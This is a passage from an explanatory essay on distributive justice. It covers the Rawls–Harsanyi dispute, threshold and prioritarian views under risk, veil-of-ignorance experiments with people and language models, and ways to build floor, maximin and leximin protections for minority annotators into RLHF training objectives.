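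But if the chance is one in a thousand, the gamble has an expected utility of 99.9, and they should take it. So a steep curve doesn't rule out the gamble at every probability. Rawls must either keep probabilities out of the original position or hold that no chance of further gains, however good, can justify any risk to basic liberties. He suggests the latter. He writes that some interests are "not negotiable", and that parties who gambled with religious freedom would show that they didn't understand what religious belief means to people. He denies that every interest can be traded for every other at some rate.

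*Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* (Daskal 2015) identifies this as the central disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi. Daskal thinks the most natural way to defend Rawls against Harsanyi is to reject continuity, but he doubts that many values are discontinuous. A headache matters far less than the projects that shape a life, yet most of us would take a painkiller that had a tiny chance of disrupting those projects. Daskal allows that a discontinuity might still support part of Rawls's principle of equal basic liberties.

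Daskal concludes that this reply fails as a defence of the difference principle. That seems right, since it is hard to see why value should drop sharply between the bottom group's income under the difference principle and a somewhat lower income that still supports a decent life. Rawls had already dropped maximin reasoning from his comparison with restricted utility. He also writes that resting the difference principle on a great aversion to uncertainty would be "a very weak argument", and criticises *A Theory of Justice* for not explaining that the principle and the maximin rule of choice merely look alike.

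In a related challenge to Rawls, R. Howe and John Roemer model the original position as a game in which groups can withdraw and hold a new lottery for their places. If people are neutral towards risk, everyone with less than the average income wants to withdraw, because their expected income from a new draw is the average. Howe and Roemer conclude that the difference principle is stable only if people are extremely averse to risk. Rawls answers that nobody wants to withdraw because his principles already secure everyone's fundamental interests. His answer explains why people wouldn't stake their liberties on another draw, but not why they would refuse to stake a modest part of their income.

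### Two ideals of impartiality

Part of the dispute is about morality rather than risk. Harsanyi points out that the equal-chance assumption can also express the moral principle that everyone's interests have the same weight. Someone who accepts that principle can use equal chances without believing that they describe a real lottery. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, similarly traces the disagreement to different moral ideals and finds no clear winner. On his account, Harsanyi's model represents an ideal of impersonality, in which we combine everybody's utilities into one measure, while Rawls's model represents autonomy, reciprocity and an impartiality that keeps persons separate. Rawls excludes probabilities for moral reasons, so the exclusion shouldn't be treated as an error in decision theory.

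This explains why neither man could persuade the other with theorems about rational choice. The theorems apply only if choosing principles for a society resembles a single person's gamble, which Otsuka denies.

Rawls also thought that a choice that followed maximin would be easier to justify to later generations. Harsanyi replied that everyone except the worst-off person could complain about an ancestor who had given that person undue priority, for instance if this deprived them of a life-saving drug. But the worst-off person could complain just as readily about an ancestor who had gambled and lost. To decide between these complaints, we have to judge how much each person's loss matters, and we can't work that out from rules for rational gambling.

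### Maximin as an approximation

In a postscript, Harsanyi concedes that maximin is useful in practice, particularly for studying taxation and income distribution. Researchers who apply it don't need to compare in detail how much different people gain from money, or to know the exact shape of anyone's utility function.

He describes a study that uses maximin to find the best marginal tax rate for the highest earners. Very high rates discourage work, so beyond some point they raise less money for the worst off. If the best rate under maximin is 50%, a utilitarian, who also counts high earners' losses, can infer that the right rate is no higher than that and probably a little lower. Harsanyi doesn't regard this as support for maximin as a moral principle, since he thinks basic principles must be exactly right. But it gives utilitarians a reason to use maximin when the data about welfare are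 poor.

### Whether threshold views escape the problem

A threshold view can be as cautious as maximin, even though it stops giving priority to people who have enough. Suppose the threshold is 10 in the Chicago case. The New York job, at 40, is certain to leave you with enough, while the flight brings some chance of falling to 0. If avoiding any chance of a shortfall has absolute priority, you must stay in New York even if that chance is one in a billion, just as under maximin.

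Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, show how this happens. They describe a policy by each person's utility in every possible state of the world and the probability of each state. Their rule applies the absolute-priority view to each state and weights the results by probability. In its simplest form, it first minimises the expected total shortfall and uses welfare above the line only to break ties. The expected shortfall is 0 in New York and 10p in Chicago, so the rule selects New York whenever p is above zero.

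The rule does depend on probabilities when every option involves a shortfall. If the line is at 50 and the chance of a crash is p, the New York job leaves you 10 short for certain, and the flight has an expected shortfall of 50p. Under the rule, you should fly if p is below 20%, but under maximin you should still stay in New York.

This flexibility helps people who are already badly off, but the rule is very restrictive for everybody else. Almost every public decision leaves someone with a chance of falling below the line, and two policies will rarely have exactly the same expected shortfall, so welfare above the line would almost never affect the choice. A city choosing between two bridges would have to build the one with the slightly lower risk of serious injury, even if the other would save a million commuters an hour a day.

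One way to relax the rule is to ask whether each person's expected utility reaches the threshold, instead of judging the outcomes themselves. With the threshold at 10, the flight passes this test if the chance of a crash is one in a billion, but it also passes if the chance is 50%, because the expected utility is still 50. When risks fall on several people, the test can also overlook deprivation that is certain to occur. Suppose two people can each have 15 for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 40 and the other 0. The toss passes because each person's expected utility is 20, even though one of them is certain to end up with 0.

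| Option | Heads | Tails | Each person's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | (15, 15) | (15, 15) | 15 |
| Coin toss | (0, 40) | (40, 0) | 20 |

If we judge prospects, nobody falls short under either option, and the coin toss is better because its expected total is 40 instead of 30, yet it is certain to leave somebody at 0. *Assessing risky social situations* makes the same kind of objection using climate change. If everyone might gain or lose depending on the scenario, their expected utilities may not fall. The change would then count as harmless under an egalitarian rule applied to prospects, even though it would count as catastrophic under the same rule once it had happened.

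If we judge outcomes, the certain option is better, because the coin toss leaves a shortfall of 10 whichever way it lands. But both people would have preferred the coin toss, which gives each a higher expected utility. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can rule out an option that improves everybody's expected utility, and that prioritarianism has the same consequence when applied to outcomes. Overruling people's preferences would matter less if they would later regret the gamble, but the rule applies even if they wouldn't.

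Prioritarianism doesn't require such extreme caution. If we use the square root of utility in the Chicago case, the flight is better whenever the chance of a crash is below about 37%. Adler and colleagues single out this difference in how the two views treat small chances of severe deprivation.

They also prove that absolute priority conflicts with maximising expected social value, if an outcome is always better when someone gains and nobody loses. In the Chicago case, the excellent job must then have a higher social value than the poor job, and the poor job a higher value than death. The flight therefore has the higher expected value if the chance of death is small enough, but absolute priority forbids it however small the chance. Harsanyi's complaint about continuity applies here too, with the line in place of the worst outcome.

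Adler and colleagues discuss a version that avoids the conflict by ignoring differences in welfare above the line. This version is continuous and maximises expected social value. But in the Chicago case it counts both jobs as equally good, so the flight has no benefit to outweigh its risk, and you must still stay in New York. This version therefore requires as much caution as before, and it no longer counts gains above the line as improvements.

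Capping the probability of falling below the line would allow small risks. For instance, we could require that nobody's chance exceeds one in 10,000, and then maximise the expected total. A floor constraint needs such a cap too, because hardly any policy can guarantee that nobody will fall below the floor. But the cap is a second number to justify, and a policy just over it fails however large its benefits are. The cap's effect also depends on what it applies to. If a million people each have a chance of one in 10,000, we should expect about 100 of them to fall below the line. If one person faces that chance in 1,000 independent decisions, their chance of falling below the line at least once is about 9.5%. A cap on probability alone also treats falling just below the line the same as falling to 0.

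A weighted threshold view avoids these difficulties by giving up absolute priority. If the line is at 10 and each unit below it counts 100 times as much as a unit above it, the New York job scores 1,030, the Chicago job 1,090 and death 0. You should then fly if the chance of a crash is below about 5.5%. If each unit below the line counts 10,000 times as much, the cut-off falls to about 0.06%. The weight on deprivation determines how much risk is acceptable, and a small enough chance of falling below the line can always be worth taking.

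## What people choose when they do not know their own position

Rawls and Harsanyi both considered what people would choose if they did not know their place in society, and they reached opposite conclusions by argument alone. Since the 1980s, political scientists and economists have studied this choice in experiments. Participants, usually students, pick a rule for dividing money before they learn which share will be theirs. When a guaranteed minimum is among the options, most groups choose it, and hardly any choose maximin, which raises the lowest income as far as possible. Support for maximin grows, though, when getting the worst share means losing more than a little money.

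### Groups that had to agree

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, describe the best-known of these experiments, whose first results they had published with Cheryl Eavey in 1987. They recruited students at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw and put them in groups of five. A booklet introduced four principles:

- **Maximising the floor.** The most just distribution is the one with the highest lowest income. This option stood for the difference principle.
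- **Maximising the average.** The most just distribution has the highest average income, as Harsanyi thought.
- **Maximising the average with a floor constraint.** Whoever chooses this principle has to name the minimum income.
- **Maximising the average with a range constraint.** The gap between the highest and lowest incomes must stay within an amount that the chooser names.

Groups could also propose their own principles. The students practised on problems like the one below, where each row shows how much five income classes would receive, from poorest to richest. The averages are calculated for equally sized classes.

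| Distribution | Poorest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Richest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $13,000 | $24,000 | $27,000 | $32,000 | $21,600 |
| 2 | $13,000 | $17,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $16,000 | $21,000 | $24,000 | $31,000 | $21,200 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $16,000 | $19,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $18,200 |

Maximising the floor selects distribution 4, and maximising the average selects distribution 1. A floor of $14,000 selects distribution 3, and a range limit of $16,000 selects distribution 2.

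After passing a test on the principles, each student made four choices alone, drew a slip that assigned them to an income class, and earned $1 for every $10,000 of income. In one example, a student in the lowest class would earn 60 cents under the highest average, $1.00 with a floor of $10,000, and $1.30 under the highest floor. The group then discussed the principles, for about 25 minutes on average, and voted by secret ballot. If all five agreed, the experimenters drew a distribution that fitted their principle and assigned the students to classes at random. Otherwise, the experimenters drew any distribution at random. The students knew that the stakes were much higher in this part, but they didn't know which distributions were available.

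Of the 81 groups that agreed on a principle, 63 (78%) chose the highest average with a floor constraint. Ten chose the highest average without a constraint, seven chose a range constraint, and one chose the highest floor. Seven other groups failed to agree, all in Warsaw, where the organisers ended the session at the first deadlock. North American groups could keep talking and always reached agreement when the rules required it.

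Frohlich and Oppenheimer varied the design across the 81 groups to see whether the result depended on it. Some groups practised with lower floors and higher top incomes, which should have made the bottom class more frightening. Others started with a credit of $40 and chose how to distribute losses from it. One set of booklets never mentioned justice. In another version, the students earned their income by correcting spelling mistakes in passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, and had to choose a principle before they knew what the task would be.

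The transcripts show why the floor constraint was popular. Students worried that people at the bottom would go hungry or turn to crime, but they also wanted to reward work and keep the chance of a high income. One wanted to be rich without "the feeling that there are people hungry". Many saw a cap on the range as a pointless limit on what they could earn.

These results count against the prediction that people behind a veil of ignorance will choose the difference principle, but they are weaker evidence of agreement about justice than the 78% figure suggests. The floor constraint was much more flexible than the first two principles. A group could set the floor high and come close to the difference principle, or low and come close to maximising the average. Students who disagreed about how much protection the poor should have could therefore vote for the same principle and bargain over how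 high to set the floor.

The average floor the groups chose was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American sites, slightly above a hypothetical poverty level of $10,000, but $19,733 in Warsaw. In the practice problem above, a floor of $11,000 would change nothing, because even distribution 1 gives the lowest class $12,000. In the example with the slips, it would rule out the distribution with the highest average, which gives the lowest class $6,000, but would not require the highest possible floor, $13,000. So the North American groups typically wanted to protect people from poverty, but not to guarantee the lowest class as much as possible.

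A later study of group discussion, *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?*, found similar preferences among 470 people aged 18 to 78, who met in 94 groups. When they ranked four principles, the floor constraint had an average rank of 1.59, where 1 is best. Eleven per cent ranked the highest floor first, and 16% ranked no taxes or redistribution first. These are individual rankings, so the need to compromise can't be the only reason the floor constraint was popular.

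People agree much more readily that there should be a minimum income than on how high it should be. The groups in this study set an average minimum of $27,074, but individual groups ranged from nothing to $50,000. The researchers also varied the number of women in each group and whether it decided by majority or unanimously. Among mixed groups that used majority rule, those with more women than men set a minimum about $3,600 higher, but this estimate is imprecise because there were only 31 such groups. Under unanimity the difference was less than $100, but groups with a liberal majority set a minimum about $8,300 higher than other groups.

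### Judging a society from outside

In *Doing Rawls Justice*, Michelbach, Scott and colleagues (2003) removed self-interest in a different way, by telling 667 students at two Houston universities to imagine they were outside observers advising another society. Each student rated nine income distributions from 0 to 10. Average income was $32,000, $42,000 or $55,000, and the richest fifth had between two and nine times as much as the poorest fifth. The students earned nothing from their ratings and didn't have to agree with anyone.

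The researchers then checked whether each student's ratings fitted a strategy such as always preferring more equality or always preferring a higher average. They could classify 76% of the students, and 18% of those fitted maximin, or about 14% of the whole sample. This is a far larger share than one group in 81. An individual who favours maximin can express that view in a rating, but in a group of five she has to persuade four other people.

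The study can't show how many students would have preferred a floor constraint, because none of the strategies corresponded to it. It did include an indirect test, in which some students read that the poverty line was $10,000 and others that it was $15,000. In the three most unequal distributions, the income of the poorest fifth fell between the two. Women rated these distributions lower when the poorest fifth was below the line, but men's ratings did not change significantly. Michelbach and colleagues suspect that dislike of inequality hid some of the effect. Even with the lower poverty line, 42% of students rated the most unequal distribution with a high average at 0 or 1, which left little room for a lower score.

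### Raising the cost of the worst outcome

Losing a dollar in a laboratory is very different from losing the rights, opportunities and income that Rawls called primary goods. In *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, Teng, Wang and Yang therefore designed an experiment for students at National Taiwan University in which a low share also deprived participants of something they needed later.

Each student chose how to divide money between two players without knowing which player they would be. The most unequal division was (240, 0). Each step towards equality took 20 units from the first player and gave only 10 to the second, until both had 80. Maximin selects (80, 80), while (240, 0) has the highest average.

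The players then earned more money, 30 units for each on-screen slider they moved to exactly the halfway point. Students completed 12.7 sliders on average with a display of each slider's position and 5.6 without it, and they had tried both before choosing a division. In one version of the experiment, only players who had received at least 75 units could see the display. In another the threshold was 35, and in a third everybody could see it.

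When everyone had the display regardless, 14% of students (10 of 70) chose (80, 80), the maximin division. When the threshold was 75, 54% did (33 of 61). The divisions on offer were the same, but more students chose maximin because the lower share now had worse consequences.

But (80, 80) is also what several rival rules recommend at this threshold. It is the only efficient division that gives both players at least 75, so a floor constraint set at 75 selects it, and so does the headcount view with its line there. Someone who simply wants the highest expected earnings will usually choose it too. Let d be the number of extra sliders a student can complete with the display. Compared with always having the display, (240, 0) carries a one-in-two chance of losing 30d units, so (80, 80) has the higher expected value if

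80 > 120 − 15d,

which holds when d is at least 3. The average student's d was more than 7. Teng and colleagues accept this implication. They read Rawls as recommending the difference principle because it is the rational choice when so much is at stake, and they found that two-thirds of the students who chose (80, 80) were maximising their own expected utility, given their attitudes to risk.

The version with a threshold of 35 separates the rules better. A floor constraint at 35 selects (160, 40), because it gives both players the display and has a higher total than (80, 80). The share of students choosing (160, 40) rose from 11% to 21%, though this rise could be due to chance. In the statistical analysis, expected utility helped explain the choices in this version, but a special preference for maximin did not.

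In later sessions, the researchers replaced the display with a margin of error, which let a slider count as correct if it was close enough to the halfway point. Players with a larger share got a larger margin. Losing the margin was less harmful than losing the display, because a gamble between the largest margin and none led to about as many completed sliders as an equal division (12.1 against 11.6). When only the margins were at stake, 35% of students (14 of 40) still chose the equal division, compared with 21% (8 of 38) when only money was. With samples this small, that difference is weak evidence. The 35% figure was also unstable. It fell to 14% in a version that combined margins with money, and rose to 66% among students who had just made the choice about money alone.

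Rawls thought maximin reasonable only when the alternatives could turn out very badly, and choosing an income distribution for a few dollars doesn't meet that condition. The low support for the highest floor in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups therefore shows little about what people would choose if their freedom or education were at risk. It is better evidence about the choice between the difference principle and restricted utility, where everyone's basic needs are already secure.

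### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Laura Weidinger and colleagues applied the veil of ignorance to AI in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023). In five studies with 2,508 participants, people chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help the members of a group, some of whom started in a better position than others. The assistant could either focus on helping the worst off or aim for the largest total for the group. Only some participants knew their own position when they chose.

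Participants who did not know their position were more likely to choose to help the worst off. Neither their attitudes to risk nor their politics adequately explained the difference, and they mentioned fairness more often when they gave their reasons. They were also more likely to keep their choice after learning their position, even when changing it would have benefited them. This suggests that not knowing their position does more than make people cautious for themselves. Teng and colleagues found less evidence of this when only money was at stake, since students divided it in much the same way whether or not the second player was a real person who would be paid.

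Participants in Weidinger's studies could not choose a guaranteed minimum, so the studies can't show whether people prefer maximin to it. Someone who wanted the assistant to bring everybody up to a decent level and then maximise the total would probably have had to choose helping the worst off, as would a prioritarian.

The veil of ignorance doesn't always increase support for the worst off. In an experiment by Kaisa Herne and Maria Suojanen, which Teng and colleagues summarise, 60% of participants followed the difference principle when they knew their positions, but few did behind the veil. Those who knew their positions stood to lose a great deal if they failed to agree unanimously, which may have given the people at the bottom more bargaining power than usual.

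### What language models choose

Companies and researchers increasingly use language models to advise on decisions about resources, and some now give the models the same tests as people. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with 33 groups of AI agents, each a language model playing a participant like those in the original study. The agents took turns to speak, and their payoffs were symbolic.

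The floor constraint was again the most common choice, made by 29 of the 33 AI groups. One group chose the highest average, three failed to agree, and none chose the highest floor. Of the 34 human groups that Deck and colleagues used for comparison, 23 chose the floor constraint and seven failed to agree. The AI groups look much more uniform on these counts, partly because the seven human failures correspond to the Warsaw sessions that ended at the first deadlock. Among groups that agreed, the difference is smaller: 29 of 30 AI groups and 23 of 27 human groups chose the floor constraint.

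The result also depended on the model and the language. With Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose the highest floor and 15 chose the floor constraint. With American models, 4 groups chose the highest floor and 21 chose the floor constraint. When the researchers described the agents in English, 30 of 34 groups chose the floor constraint, but in Spanish only 17 did, and 15 failed to agree. Language models do not all favour the same principle. Because the original experiment is famous, some models may have been repeating what they had read about it.

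Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave models the harder task of working out a fair division themselves. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro to solve ten problems that people had answered in an earlier study, and gave each model each problem 100 times. One problem involved three people, three goods and 5 units of money.

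| Person | Value of good 1 | Value of good 2 | Value of good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person gets the good with the same number and the second person also gets the money, everyone ends up at 45. This division is both equal and maximin. The largest total, 140, requires giving goods 1 and 3 to the third person, which leaves the first with at most 5. Of the human participants, 55% proposed the equal division. GPT-4o proposed it 8% of the time, Gemini 2%, and the other two models never did.

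Across the ten problems, the models tended to favour efficiency and divisions in which nobody prefers another person's share. They considered the worst-off person mainly to choose between divisions that already met this second condition. People chose equal outcomes more often than the models did. However, the models' answers reflected their skill at the task as well as their values. They often handed out goods one at a time to whoever valued each most, and they made mistakes in comparing numbers. Even when Hosseini and Khanna told them to care about the worst-off person, no model produced a maximin division in most of its answers. When the models could pick from a list of finished divisions, GPT-4o and Claude usually picked the equal one, while Gemini and Llama almost never did. All four models date from 2024, and far more capable ones have replaced them, so their calculation errors may no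 longer be typical.

Two studies from later in 2026 tested some newer models, though neither asked them to choose between maximin and a floor. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether they found their own share of a pirate treasure acceptable, and compared their answers with those of 150 people. GPT-5.6-Terra, one of the models tested, agreed with the human answers 61% of the time, less than the small model Phi-4 at 67%. One standard in the study was the maximin share, the value you could guarantee yourself if you divided the treasure into four parts and received the worst of them. Models were stricter than people, and were much less likely to accept a bundle that met only a standard of this kind than one that gave them a full quarter of the total value. They almost never agreed to a swap that would help another pirate at their own expense, which people sometimes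 did.

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports how 11 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, chose between four principles of medical ethics. Every model favoured justice over the other three, but they treated justice as equal shares more often than as priority for those in need. Dividing resources equally is a different mistake from neglecting the worst off, and it would be fatal in a shortage like the one Frankfurt imagined.

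### From agreement to justice

Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that if people with different backgrounds reach the same agreement without knowing their own positions, the agreement has some claim to be just. They compare this veil of ignorance to the old method of sharing a cake, where one person cuts and the other chooses. The cutter has a reason to cut fairly because she doesn't know which piece she will get. They therefore checked whether the participants' backgrounds could explain their choices, and found similar preferences in Poland and North America despite large differences in the students' attitudes and finances.

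Evidence of this kind is relevant to some arguments about maximin. For example, Rawls's appeal to the strains of commitment is harder to make for a principle that almost no group will adopt. Knowing that a guaranteed minimum wins wide support is also useful to a government or company that needs public consent.

It is much harder to conclude from people's agreement that a rule is right. Deck and colleagues warn against deriving what ought to be done from what people or AI agents do. If the Taiwanese students had all been keen gamblers, they might have agreed on (240, 0), but their agreement would not have answered the complaint of the player left with nothing. The experiments also cover only the rules participants could choose from, which never included leximin or a rule that minimises the total shortfall. In the slider experiment, support for the equal division rose from 14% to 54% when the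 experimenters changed the consequences of a low share. Anyone who thinks that agreement behind a veil determines what is just has to say which version has the right stakes, and the participants' choices can't settle that.

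## Protecting the worst off in an AI system's objective

Participants in Weidinger's studies chose a principle, stated in words, for an AI assistant. A developer who wants a system to follow such a principle has to turn it into a quantity that training can maximise. The usual method maximises something close to the average annotator's approval, which can serve a minority badly.

### How pooled preferences can fail a minority

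Most developers fit language models to people's preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators choose the response they prefer from each pair. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each response a score. If two responses score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

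If the developer pools everyone's comparisons, each response gets a single score regardless of who will read it. Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer detailed answers and 20% always prefer short ones. The reward model fits the average by scoring detailed answers about 1.4 points higher, and training pushes the language model towards detailed answers for everybody. Because a comparison records which response people prefer but not by how much, the scores would be the same whether the minority found detailed answers slightly tedious or unusable.

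*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect more exactly. If a model gives each response as often as a pooled reward model predicts that people would choose it, everyone fares, on average, as if the system picked an annotator at random for each question and gave that annotator's answer. The 20% would get the answer they prefer a fifth of the time. Training that pushes harder towards the highest score can mean they get it less often.

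In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups and measured how well a reward model trained on their pooled choices predicted each group's choices. When the groups were the same size, the model correctly predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy rose to 72% for the first group and fell to 42% for the second, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

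Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, report a similar gap among 60 simulated raters, with 56% for the best-served group and 40–41% for the other two. They call the best-served group the majority, but each group had 20 raters. Their result is therefore poor evidence about the effect of group size, though it suggests that a pooled model can also fail groups that are no smaller than the others.

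### Writing the rules as objectives

Each rule becomes a training objective if we apply it to Uᵢ, the average welfare that person i gets from a system's decisions. Under the floor constraint, for example, training maximises U₁ + … + Uₙ subject to Uᵢ ≥ f for every i.

Maximin, leximin and the floor constraint are fairly easy to optimise if the system can mix its responses, for example by giving one answer 70% of the time and another 30%. Each person's average welfare is then the average of their welfare under each response, weighted by how often the system gives it. To apply maximin, we find the largest number s such that Uᵢ ≥ s for every i. This is a linear programme, a problem in which both the goal and the limits are weighted sums, and standard software can solve very large ones. Applying the floor constraint or minimising the total shortfall also takes one linear programme, while leximin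 takes a series of them. Training a neural network is messier, but these objectives still give the training method a direction of improvement.

The number of people who reach a threshold is usually hard to maximize. If the threshold is 10, raising someone from 3 to 9 leaves the count unchanged, so a method that works by small improvements can't detect the gain. Mixing policies doesn't help either. If one policy gives two people (10, 0) and another gives them (0, 10), each brings one person to the threshold, but an even mix gives (5, 5) and brings neither person to it. The software may have to search for the largest set of people who can all reach the threshold together. With 2,387 people there are more than 10^718 possible sets, and no known method solves every problem of this kind quickly.

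A developer could replace the sudden jump at the line with a smooth S-shaped curve. But an S-curve is steepest near the line and almost flat far below it, so training would most strongly reward helping people who were already just below the line. That would reproduce the upward transfers that make the headcount view hard to accept.

### Training for the lowest group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, was an early attempt to apply maximin to a language model. It first sorts the annotators into groups by assigning each one to whichever of several reward models best predicts their choices, retraining each reward model on its own annotators, and repeating until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model in steps, each time finding the group with the lowest average reward and adjusting the model to raise that group's reward.

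Chakraborty and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF on Tulu2-7B, a small open model. When they trained the model on a reward pooled from a majority and a minority group in a ratio of ten to one, its responses beat the original model's 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. With MaxMin-RLHF, the figures were 57.5% and 60%. It is encouraging that the minority gained a lot and the majority lost nothing. However, GPT-4 acted as both annotators and judge, and the groups' simple, consistent tastes made them easier to sort than real annotators are.

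The method also has to learn what the worst-off group wants, which is difficult if few annotators belong to that group. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated one of the original experiments with minorities of different sizes and found that MaxMin-RLHF served a minority poorly when the minority supplied less than about 20% of the data. Their alternative assumes that the groups share some tastes. It learns these tastes from everybody's comparisons and uses each group's own comparisons only to learn how much weight the group gives to each taste.

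In a film-review writing task where the minority supplied 1% of the data, this raised the minority's average score from 0.590 to 0.687. Training on the group's true preferences would have given 0.808. On school mathematics problems, the shared method did better when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less, but MaxMin-RLHF did better at 15% and 20%. Mukherjee and colleagues built a shared taste into both tasks, so the benefit might be smaller for a minority that has little in common with everyone else. Both methods still require asking enough people from the minority.

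### Computing leximin from weighted totals

Maximising a total is often much easier than applying leximin directly. For example, if people value each indivisible good separately, giving each good to whoever values it most maximises the total, but finding the single allocation with the highest minimum is a hard search problem. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2025) shows that if we allow lotteries between allocations, a method for maximising weighted totals is enough to find the leximin solution.

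Weighted totals can show that no lottery would do more for the worst off. Suppose one option gives two people welfare of (12, 0) and another gives them (0, 6). Choosing the first option a third of the time gives each person an average of 4. If the first person's welfare counts for one third and the second's for two thirds, both options have a weighted total of 4, and so does every lottery between them. The lower of two numbers can't be greater than a weighted average of them, so no lottery can give both people an average above 4.

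The general method repeatedly runs a program that maximises a weighted total of welfare, using different weights each time. Each run either finds an option that would improve the current lottery or helps to show that no such option exists. The method first maximises the lowest expected welfare. It then maximises the sum of the two lowest while keeping the lowest at its maximum, then the sum of the three lowest, and so on until it has covered everyone. If the program is only guaranteed to find options with at least 90% of the largest weighted total, the resulting lottery is still at least as good under leximin as any other lottery would be if everyone's welfare in it were cut to 90% of its level.

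The method requires non-negative utilities and applies leximin to expected welfare. This is a reasonable standard for an assistant that answers the same people thousands of times, because their average experience will be close to the expectation. It is much less reassuring for a single decision, since one of the two people in the example is certain to end up with 0. Tests of expected utility had the same problem in the coin-toss case.

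### A floor as extra weight

Wojtowicz and colleagues study floors for decisions that affect many people at once. They assume each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features and measure each person's welfare relative to a system that decides every question by coin toss.

Suppose a system has to choose which of two patients gets a kidney. One has waited 3 years longer, and the other would gain 10 more years of life. If the system picks the longer-waiting patient 80% of the time, that is 30 percentage points more often than a coin would, so its effect relative to the coin is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 years of waiting and 0.3 × (−10) = −3 years of life. Someone who weights a year of waiting at 2 and a year of life at 0.1 gets a welfare of 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5. Someone with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 gets 0.45 − 1.2 = −0.75 and would have preferred the coin.

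Wojtowicz and colleagues average these effects over all the questions the system faces and call the resulting list of numbers the system's impact. Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the set of possible impacts is convex with flat sides, so maximising total welfare subject to a floor is a linear programme.

The assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because the features can include squares or combinations of other features. When Wojtowicz and colleagues added squared terms, predictions clearly improved only for the kidney data. Ignoring the squared terms when people's utilities included them would have reduced total welfare by between 0.9% and 4.0% across four datasets. Missing features are a bigger worry, because the floor doesn't protect a person from losing something they care about if the list leaves it out.

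The planner maximises w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ subject to Uᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i, where wᵢ is the weight the planner gives to person i and bᵢ is that person's floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the solution also maximises a weighted sum with no floors, in which person i's weight is wᵢ + ηᵢ. The extra weight ηᵢ is never negative, and it is zero for anyone who ends up above their floor.

We can see this in the original five options if each person keeps the same place in every profile and the system can mix options. With a floor of 5, the best mix uses A a third of the time and B the rest, which gives (5, 7, 22). Only the first person is at the floor, and their extra weight is 9.

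| Option | Profile | Total | Total with 9 extra units of weight on the first person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 9, 40) | 52 | 79 |
| B | (6, 6, 13) | 25 | 79 |
| C | (6, 7, 11) | 24 | 78 |
| D | (5, 9, 12) | 26 | 71 |
| E | (0, 10, 10) | 20 | 20 |
| Best mix | (5, 7, 22) | 34 | 79 |

The extra weight also equals the amount the total falls for each unit the floor rises, so raising the floor from 5 to 5.1 would lower the total by 0.9. With these weights, A, B and every mix of the two tie at 79, so the system still needs the floor to find the right mix.

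A prioritarian decides in advance how much more a badly off person's benefits count. With a floor, those benefits get whatever weight is needed to raise the person to it. If each unit for the first person took 1,000 units from the others, the extra weight would be about 1,000. Knight's objection that absolute priority can demand too much therefore also applies to floors, but only until everyone has reached the floor.

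### Four places to put the floor

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest four floors:

- **The coin-toss level.** Nobody does worse than they would if the system decided every question at random.
- **The random-annotator level.** Nobody does worse than they would if the system picked a person at random and made that person's favourite choices.
- **A limited loss.** Nobody falls below the coin-toss level by more than a set fraction, such as 5%, of the most they could have gained.
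- **The max-min value.** Everyone gets at least the highest level that the system can guarantee to all of them.

Each of these floors is always achievable. A system that tosses coins meets the coin-toss and limited-loss floors, one that follows random annotators meets the random-annotator floor, and the max-min value is achievable by definition. The first three also avoid the problem of comparing welfare between people, because they compare each person's welfare only with what that person would get from another system. Doubling all of someone's utilities would therefore not change whether they are above their floor. The max-min value requires comparing welfare levels between people, as maximin does. None of the four is a level at which people have enough in the sense used in threshold views. A developer who wanted such a floor would have to choose it separately, perhaps by a vote of the people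 affected.

Maximising the total subject to a floor at the max-min value breaks maximin's ties differently from leximin. In the five-option example, it selects B, (6, 6, 13), while leximin selects C, (6, 7, 11). The floor is enough for a developer who wants to protect only the worst-off person, but someone who accepts Hammond equity has the same reason to help the second worst off as the worst off.

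### What the floors cost

Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the effects of these floors using people's choices about kidneys, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. The language-model data come from Community Alignment, a collection of more than 200,000 comparisons by annotators in five countries. The researchers kept only the 2,387 annotators who had answered at least 20 questions. They described each response by 15 features and estimated how much weight each annotator gave to each feature.

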